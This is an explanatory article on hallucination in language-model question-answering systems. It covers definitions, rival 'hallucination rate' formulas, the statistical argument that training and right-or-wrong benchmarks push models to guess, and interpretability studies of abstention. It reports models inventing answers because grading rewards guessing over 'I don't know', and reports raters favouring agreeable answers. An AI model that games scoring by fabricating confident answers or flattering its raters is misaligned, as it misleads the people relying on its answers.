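# Hallucination in question-answering systems built on language models: instructing the model to admit ignorance compared with retrieving documents

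## What a question-answering system does and what counts as a hallucination

A question-answering system takes a question and returns an answer, both in ordinary language. Most now use a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of writing to produce text. These systems handle a very wide range of questions, but they sometimes state an invented fact as fluently as a true one. Researchers call this hallucination. Two common remedies are to instruct the model to admit when it does not know the answer, and to retrieve documents for each question and have the model answer from those. Developers can use both.

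### How the system produces an answer

A language model generates text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred steps, and the prediction itself never involves looking up a fact.

Developers build these models in two stages, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes for working scientists. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts well across a huge collection of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nothing in that text marks statements as true or false; the model receives only examples of fluent writing. The collection ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable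 5.1 (September 2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026, so that model needs an outside source for anything later. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, typically by rewarding the kinds of answers human raters prefer.

The organisation that deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, text that the software places before every user's question. It may set the tone, name the organisation or restrict the topics. It may also contain an admission instruction, which tells the model to abstain when it is unsure or when the documents lack the answer. Abstaining means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know" or asking for more information. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, used a short admission instruction that told the model to make it clear if it did not know or needed more context, because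 this was better than getting the answer wrong.

Suppose a small charity lends out tools and puts a help assistant on its website. If the assistant is given only the system prompt and the question, it answers closed-book, meaning from what the model learned in training. That may be enough for a question about which drill bit suits brick, which many published texts cover. It is no use for a question about the deposit on the charity's ladder, which probably appears in no training text.

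Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is meant for questions like the one about the ladder. The software searches a collection of documents, or the web, for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. If the search went well, the model predicts its answer from a text that includes the charity's own price list. This doesn't change the model's training. Developers often add an instruction to use only the supplied passages.

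Recalling facts and using sources are partly separate skills. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested models on closed-book questions, questions that called for web search, and requests about a supplied document. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 31% of the closed-book questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 52%, but on the search questions Claude scored 73% and GPT-4.1 scored 65%. The two sets contained different questions, so the figures don't measure how much search adds, but they show that a closed-book ranking is a poor guide to choosing a model for a system with retrieval.

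### False, unsupported, or both

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. One offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another an investment fund, and the third "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked where the letters came from.

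Defining a hallucination as a false statement does not specify what the statement should be checked against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything in a summary that the original article did not support, even if it was true. The word came to mean a false claim about the world only later, when people began asking models questions without supplying any text. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is correct by the standard of general knowledge, but it is a hallucination by the summarisation standard because it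 contradicts the passage.

Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who measures hallucination should specify what counts as the truth, what the model could see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. An answer then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. A claim can also be unknown. In another of their examples, the user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country invented for a Marx Brothers film, and the retrieved document describes it as fictional, with no real capital. The model nevertheless names a capital and adds a population of two million. The capital is false, but the population is unknown because nothing available settles it, and Liu and colleagues would not automatically call it a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. Its test of short factual questions counts an answer as hallucinated if the grader cannot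 verify it.

So there are two checks to run on an answer, one against the world and one against the supplied documents. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, speaks of factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. An answer is faithful when the documents support every claim in it, whether or not the documents are true. The two checks can disagree:

- The charity has raised its ladder deposit from £15 to £20 but left the old price list in the collection. The assistant answers £15. The answer is faithful and false.
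- A document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. Asked where they took place according to the document, a model answers Paris. The answer is true about the world and contradicts the source. Bang and colleagues, who devised this case, count it as a hallucination.

Bang and colleagues would restrict the word further, to conflicts with the training text or the user's input. On their account, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 that still names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games in late 2024 is out of date but has not hallucinated. The distinction is reasonable because outdated knowledge has to be fixed with new knowledge, but it doesn't help a member of the charity who turns up with the wrong deposit. For a system that people rely on for answers, the broader sense is more useful, in which a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported and that the model presents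 as fact. The £15 answer is a hallucination in this sense because it is false, although the price list is what needs correcting.

### Four outcomes and several "hallucination rates"

A response to a question with a single right answer can be correct, partly correct, wrong, or an abstention. Jackson and colleagues illustrate these outcomes with the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is wrong. The model abstains if it replies that it is not certain without checking a reliable source.

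Whether a hedged answer counts as wrong or as an abstention depends partly on the grading rules, so hedging can raise a model's error count on one test and its abstention count on another. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its rules mark an answer as incorrect if any part contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. For example, a model is marked wrong if it names the right footballer but adds that it thinks another one scored too, though it isn't totally sure. Under the grading instructions of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later revision, a hedged answer that lists several candidates without committing to one counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues likewise record an abstention when a model says it doesn't know the answer and then suggests two names.

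Even with the grading rules settled, there are several ways to summarize the counts. Suppose the charity tests its closed-book assistant on 100 questions and gets 53 correct answers, 2 partly correct, 27 wrong and 18 abstentions.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53 correct / 100 questions | 53% |
| Wrong over all questions | 27 / 100 | 27% |
| Wrong over attempted questions | 27 / (100 − 18) | 33% |
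| Wrong over questions not answered correctly | 27 / (100 − 53) | 57% |

Each of the last three is called the "hallucination rate" somewhere in the literature. OpenAI and Kalai and colleagues use the term for wrong answers divided by all questions. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted questions. Jackson and colleagues divide by the questions the model did not get right, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of their test, keeps that formula. A statement that an assistant hallucinates 27% or 57% of the time means very little without the denominator.

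Dividing the number of wrong answers by all questions gives how often a user meets a false answer. Dividing it by attempted questions comes closer to the chance that an answer the user has already received is false. Dividing it by questions not answered correctly isolates what happens when the model lacks the right answer, and this rate can be very high even for a system that rarely lacks it.

Real models can also rank differently depending on which rate is used. All three rates can be calculated for two models of late 2025 from the closed-book results of Cheng and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, and GPT-5 mini to about 16%. GPT-5 mini attempted only a third of the questions and got 50% of those wrong, against 22% of attempted questions for Gemini. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, Gemini answered 94% wrongly instead of declining,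 and GPT-5 mini 19%. GPT-5 mini therefore does better on the first and third rates and much worse on the second, but its accuracy was only 16%, against 76% for Gemini.

Accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI compares two of its own models on SimpleQA, where o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, with 24% of questions answered correctly against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. However, o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

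### Where the wrong answers come from

For comparing remedies, wrong over all questions is the most convenient measure, because it splits into two sources of error:

share of wrong answers = u·g + (1 − u)·e

The gap share, u, is the share of questions whose answer the system has neither learned nor retrieved. The guess rate, g, is the share of those questions that the system answers anyway and gets wrong. The system has learned or retrieved the answer to the remaining questions, a share of 1 − u, and e is the share of these that it still gets wrong, for example by mixing up two similar products.

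In the charity's trial, 40 of the 100 questions concerned its own rules: deposits, late fees, opening hours. The model had learned none of them, so u = 0.4. It invented an answer to 24 of the 40 and abstained on 16, so g = 0.6. The other 60 questions were about tools in general, and it got 3 of them wrong, so e = 0.05. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.27, which matches the 27 wrong answers. (Had the assistant guessed an opening time correctly by luck, that guess would not count towards g, which covers only wrong ones.)

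A tester can observe g almost directly by asking about things that do not exist, because every such question falls in the gap. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of this kind. The researchers asked 57 models to classify 200 made-up species names and explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species. About a third of the replies across all models were invented. The rate for individual models ran from 0.5% to 92%, so g varies widely between models even when all of them have the same permission to abstain. A model's rate on invented bacteria may not carry over to typical help-desk questions, such as those about deposits and late fees.

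The other term is harder to determine for a closed-book system. Bang and colleagues separate errors due to knowledge gaps from errors in handling knowledge that the model should have. They test the latter with questions drawn from Wikipedia, assuming the models trained on it. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, declined to answer only 4% of these questions and got 45% of the rest wrong. But a model can fail to learn a fact that appears in its training text, and a question about such a fact belongs in the gap, so the 45% can't be taken as the value of e.

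Retrieval appears to affect u, while the admission instruction appears to affect g. Bang and colleagues make a similar distinction: abstaining prevents invented content but adds no knowledge, whereas retrieval can add it. Suppose the charity loads its handbook and the search finds the rule for 20 of the 40 questions. Then u falls to 0.2, and with g and e unchanged, the share of wrong answers drops from 27% to 16%. If the charity instead adds an instruction that halves g to 0.3, the share drops to 15%. The error rates are nearly the same, but the handbook raises correct answers from 53 to about 71, if the assistant handles the newly covered questions as well as it handled the general ones, while the instruction leaves correct answers at 53 and raises abstentions from 18 to 30.

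That calculation assumes that each remedy changes only one quantity, which needs to be tested against measurements. Retrieved passages could raise g if a passage that is merely on the right topic makes the model more likely to answer, or raise e if the passage is out of date. An instruction to admit ignorance could make the assistant abstain on questions about drill bits that it would otherwise have answered correctly. The formula would miss that loss because an abstention is not a wrong answer, so the number of correct answers has to be reported too.

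## Why training leaves models that invent facts

An assistant with no information about the charity's late fees could say so, but it often makes up a fee instead. In a *Nature* article of April 2026, which grew out of OpenAI's preprint of September 2025, Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers train and test models. They argue that pretraining leaves a model that fills gaps with plausible inventions, even if all of the training text is true. Post-training could then teach the model to abstain, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing.

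### Errors from error-free text

Real training text contains falsehoods, and models repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that all training text is valid, so they expect real models to make more errors than their analysis predicts.

Even with this assumption, proving that a model must make errors is not simple, because some models make none. A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only recites its training documents. But both are poor at predicting new text, and pretraining optimises prediction. A perfect predictor would also make no errors, but training it would require an unrealistic amount of text. The argument is therefore about models that predict well after training on a finite sample.

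It compares generation with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. All the plausible statements on a subject fall into two sets, V for the valid ones and E for the errors. For birthdays, V contains each person's true date and E contains the other 364. The easier task is then a test in which each item must be classified as valid or not. Half of the items come from the same source as the training text, and are therefore valid, while the other half are picked uniformly at random from E.

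Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to answer "valid" if the model's probability for the text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates belongs to E.
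- The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the rule gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the difference between how often the model produces one of these texts and how often the training source does.

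The proof treats the rule's two kinds of mistake separately. One kind is accepting an error as valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because all the errors share half of the test equally. The model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice their share of the test to the error rate.

Now suppose the rule rejects valid texts because the model gives them a low probability. The training source produces such low-probability texts with a frequency equal to twice their share of the test. The model must produce low-probability texts about equally often, to within δ. Very little of this output can be valid, since there are only |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

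For example, suppose the source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the training sample includes 800. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The model reproduces the 800 birthdays correctly. It mentions the other 200 people as often as the source does, but spreads its guesses evenly over all 365 dates. Each guess has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the rule rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. These 200 make up 10% of the test, so the bound is 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because about one in 365 of its guesses is correct.

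A model can escape the bound if δ is large. One that always answers "I don't know" has a δ close to 1, so the bound allows it an error rate of zero. However, pretraining tends to make δ small, because it penalises the model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If the model produced its high-probability texts too rarely overall, multiplying all their probabilities by a constant would reduce the penalty, and training would tend to make that change. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the penalty with respect to this constant, so it should be near zero once training has settled. A near-zero δ is only a weak form of calibration, since even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability satisfies it.

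### Birthdays, capitals and facts that appear once

A model can learn spelling from examples because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model can only know the ones in its training text. Counting the facts that appear exactly once in that text gives an estimate of how many are missing. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate of missing mass, and the idea goes back to Alan Turing.

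Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and for 200 of them, the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the text. If we hide one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't mention that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the hidden one, so the chance that it gives a birthday the model has never seen is also about 20%.

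If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it states. Kalai and colleagues call the share of facts that appear once the singleton rate. A model could in principle memorise those birthdays, so the invented dates are for people whose birthdays never appeared. Nothing in training can favour the true date of a missing birthday. In Kalai and colleagues' proof, it is as if someone drew that date at random only after training had finished. A calibrated model still states such birthdays about as often as the source does, and nearly all of its dates are wrong.

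The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The term with N is about 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so with a billion examples and δ = 0, the 20% becomes 19%. The bound cannot be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate.

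Statements of ignorance are rare in ordinary text. *Paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a sentence beginning with "The birthday of" someone tends to continue with a date. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because a calibrated model would give that answer about as often as the answer appears in the text and invent dates the rest of the time.

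Country capitals are different because nearly all of them appear many times in the training data. Their singleton rate is about zero, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. The same is true of Einstein's birthday. The deposit on the charity's ladder is more like a birthday in an obituary, because at most one page mentions it.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which PNAS published in February 2026. They began by training bigram models, which choose each word from the previous word alone, on samples of 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and the researchers varied how often records repeated. As the share of records that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records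 in the models' output rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which is why the theorem permits fewer errors than the singleton rate alone would suggest.

They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, by training them further on a smaller set of synthetic biographies. Again, fewer one-off biographies meant fewer hallucinations. Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating a few examples. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination in the smallest T5 model by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%.

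These experiments support the general relationship more than the exact bound, because the bound's coefficients varied between models and Miao and Kearns did not strictly check the inequality. (Two of the theory's developers, Kalai and Vempala, reviewed the study for the journal.) The 40% reduction was in text that the model generated freely. When the researchers prompted the same model for a particular fact, which is closer to question answering, its error rate was about the same as before the repetition.

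### Invented references and other signs of a poor model

Missing facts don't explain invented references as well. Researchers publicise their work, so a paper's title may appear on a personal page, in a CV, on a publication server and in the reference lists of other papers. Few titles should therefore appear only once in the training text, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, because a neural network stores the titles in its training text less reliably than a database would. They do not test this explanation on references.

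The bound on the error rate still applies, because it doesn't depend on why the model misclassifies texts. For example, a trigram model chooses each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only the words "out of", which don't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both openings are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

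In a more recent example from OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. A model receives this word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes the letters awkward to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D. A better model can therefore fix some errors without learning new facts, but it can't work out a birthday that its training text never mentioned. In the formula for wrong answers, miscounted letters fall under e and invented birthdays under u·g.

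### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

The bound is weaker after post-training, which need not keep δ small. Post-training reduces hallucination. OpenAI's preprint cites evidence that training on human or AI feedback makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. To explain why models still guess, Kalai and colleagues point to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

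Under this rule, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores 0. A question has a finite number of plausible answers and at least one of them is right, so at least one has some chance of being right and an expected score above 0. A model that guesses on 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know will get about 3 points and make about 997 false statements, yet it will rank above a model that abstains on all of them and gets no points.

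Retrieval doesn't change this incentive. As OpenAI's preprint notes, guessing still scores better whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards to see how common this kind of grading is. The benchmarks cover science, mathematics, reasoning, programming, instruction following and replies to ordinary users.

| How the benchmark grades a response | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
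|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5), Humanity's Last Exam (partly multiple choice) | None |
| Automatic checks of the result | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| Rating by a language model on a 10-point scale | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing over admitting ignorance. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some problems, possibly including hallucinations.

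The review shows that the incentive is widespread among prominent tests, but not how strongly it affects any particular model. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose training data, model designs and training methods with these scores in mind. In a trial on SimpleQA, they made each of four leading models abstain whenever two of its own answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer guided by accuracy would have reason to reject it. The conflict disappeared when the prompt stated the scoring rule.

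### Human raters and unfamiliar facts

The human ratings that guide post-training can also encourage models to invent facts. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer responses that agree with them. The LessWrong post adds that raters, and the reward models that stand in for them during training, have gaps in their knowledge. A false answer that sounds right may therefore get a better rating than "I don't know".

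A human rater who misses an error rewards a false answer, whereas a benchmark with a correct answer key rewards a guess only when it is right. Giving credit for abstention would help less with such raters, because the false answer may still earn full marks. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as judges also sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics.

Fine-tuning a model on facts it did not learn in pretraining may also lead it to invent facts. Miao and Kearns cite research in which unfamiliar fine-tuning examples increased hallucination. A study cited in OpenAI's preprint found that hallucination fell at first and rose later. A plausible explanation is that these examples teach the model to give answers that its earlier training doesn't support. If so, a charity that fine-tuned a model on its handbook could make it more likely to invent answers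 to questions the handbook doesn't cover.

### Where the statistical account is weak

The singleton theorem assumes that facts are random and independent, that each fact has only one wording, and that users' questions have the same mix as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact has several wordings or the questions differ from the training examples. But facts that are not completely random should be easier to guess. A model that has never seen the charity's opening hours might say nine to five and be right. The singleton rate therefore doesn't predict how often a deployed assistant will be wrong, especially because post-training has changed its behaviour.

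Models now differ considerably in whether they invent a fact or admit they don't know it. In May 2025, OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. *Paper close reading why language models hallucinate* repeated the question in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both abstained. DeepSeek's default model still invented a date three times in a row, but it abstained when the prompt explicitly allowed it to say that it didn't know. One question can't establish a rate, but the example illustrates that post-training and the prompt can greatly affect whether a model invents a fact it lacks.

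The post's author has other doubts about the preprint, although the post covers only the abstract and introduction. He or she is not convinced that purely random facts are the reason for hallucinations, and asks why leading models hallucinate less than they used to even though their benchmark scores have kept rising. If developers simply trained models to do well on tests that reward guessing, one would expect hallucinations to increase. Kalai and colleagues agree that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. Developers evidently have other goals besides accuracy, since OpenAI released the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini although o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA. The post also raises the possibility that a developer might train a model to guess in exams and abstain elsewhere. Right-or-wrong grading is best understood as a disincentive to train models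 to abstain, which some developers have been willing to disregard.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers argue that no improvement in training could eliminate hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove a version of this claim with a diagonal argument. They number all language models, counting each stage of a model's training separately, and all possible questions. They then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. They can extend this by requiring the right answer to question 100 to differ from the answers of all the first 100 models, and likewise for every other number. Each model is then wrong about infinitely many questions.

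*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same construction and concludes that hallucination is inevitable for any learning system in an open-ended domain. The proof is valid, but its relevance to a help assistant is doubtful.

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions without being wrong often. If it failed only on questions longer than a million words, it would have infinitely many failures, but no user would ever see them. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that the probability of hallucination can come arbitrarily close to zero with suitable algorithms, enough good training data and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs are. They conclude that the diagonal argument can't explain the failures people see in practice, which must come from the data or the algorithms. For one-off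 facts, the model lacks the training data this result requires.

The other reason concerns abstention. Xu and colleagues allow each question only one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. If abstaining were always acceptable, a model that always abstained would never hallucinate, and the proof would fail. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) explicitly counts refusal as a failure. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. No model can satisfy this request, but a model that declines it has not stated anything false. OpenAI's preprint describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

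Such a system would be little use for questions nobody had anticipated. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, agrees that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer, but still considers hallucination unavoidable. To be useful, a model has to generalise beyond what it has seen. If it has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, for example, it should be able to work out 1 × 2 even if its training text never states the answer. In a changing world with no fixed set of tasks, some of its generalisations will be false. Xu distinguishes these errors from false memories of the training text, which further training can in principle correct. OpenAI's preprint reviews theoretical work that found a similar trade-off, in which a model that generalises must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid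 text.

The two sides mostly have different requirements in mind. A system can't answer every question and always be right, but it can avoid false statements by leaving some questions unanswered. It leaves the fewest unanswered if the model abstains only when its answer would have been wrong, which requires some internal signal of how likely it is to be right.

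## How far a model can tell what it does not know

An instruction to admit ignorance can help only if something in the model differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Without such a signal, the model could only abstain at random. The charity's closed-book assistant got a third of its attempted answers wrong, and random abstention would leave that share unchanged while discarding correct answers along with wrong ones.

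Kadavath and colleagues showed in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that models can largely predict whether they know the answer to a question, according to Brzezinka's *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026). *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 could identify 87% of its own mistakes on the paper's question sets when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT 67%. Those models are long out of date. Later research suggests that much of this ability to predict seems to come from familiarity with the subject of the question rather than knowledge of the answer.

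### The "can't answer" pathway in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features strengthen or suppress one another.

When Anthropic's researchers gave the model the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". When they asked the assistant the same thing as a question, its reply was an apology that it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. A group of "can't answer" features produces this apology. Any question in the chat format activates these features, so the model declines by default, which Anthropic describes as counter-intuitive. An unfamiliar name activates them further.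 A question about Michael Jordan also activates features for the basketball player, which activate "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features' activity. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

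The pathway can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy didn't write. Several "known answer" features were active, though less than for Jordan, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and co-author of the study. Some invented references may therefore occur because a model recognises an author's name but can't recall what they wrote.

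These are selected cases from one model. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Some interventions failed, such as activating the "unknown name" features to make the model decline the Jordan question. Those that worked were large compared with the features' normal activity. The pathway is probably real but only part of the mechanism.

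### Recognising a name and knowing the fact

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones.

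Strengthening the main "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 test questions. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about a nonexistent basketball player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The researchers found these features in Gemma before post-training, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have connected an existing recognition mechanism to refusals.

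Brzezinka's experiment shows how far a model's ability to recognize a name can exceed its knowledge of the subject. Brzezinka asked four Polish models of the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Brzezinka measured how well the models' internal activity separated these groups using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen item from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen item from another. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before a model produced the first word of its answer, simple statistics of its activity separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, even in the smallest model.

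But the smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest for 19. Under more lenient marking, the counts were 6 and 33. Recognition did not lead the models to abstain either. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the four models declined to answer twice and hedged once.

Current commercial models do much better than that, but they still sometimes claim to recognise people who don't exist. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of made-up names, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for about 5%.

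Recognition features may help the charity even less. A member who asks about the deposit on a ladder mentions no unfamiliar name, and ladders and deposits are familiar to any model. If the "can't answer" pathway depends mostly on names, this question could resemble the Karpathy question more than the Batkin one.

### Why the model may answer despite the signal

A model can carry information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The three question sets covered questions with no definitive answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed.

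Just before a model produces its first token, it scores every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know". If the difference is positive, the model leans towards answering. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a difference of +3.25 on an unanswerable question, so the top answer token was about 26 times as probable as the top abstention token.

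This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models did contain information about which questions were answerable. But the difference was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. A model processes text through a series of layers, and the components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. The later components often did not reverse the lean towards answering.

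Strengthening the components that favour abstention by up to three times reduced false answering from 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions, but raised false abstention from 32% to 42% of answerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues got better results from a small classifier trained to read the relevant components individually. It reduced false abstention to 13% and raised the share of correct decisions by 12 points, to 81%. The models therefore don't use all the useful information in their components when deciding whether to answer. The study didn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the harder problem for a closed-book assistant.

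Abstention can also depend on superficial cues. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B. Of these, 153 were obscure questions about events before the model's cutoff, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony. The model answered all 153 and got about two-thirds wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff, nearly all of which named a year. Kazei concludes that the date, not uncertainty about the answer, triggered the refusals.

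### Stated confidence

Most organisations that deploy a model cannot inspect its internal activity, so they have to judge from its output whether it knows an answer. The simplest way is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Calibration means that answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be calibrated without discriminating. For example, an assistant that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold.

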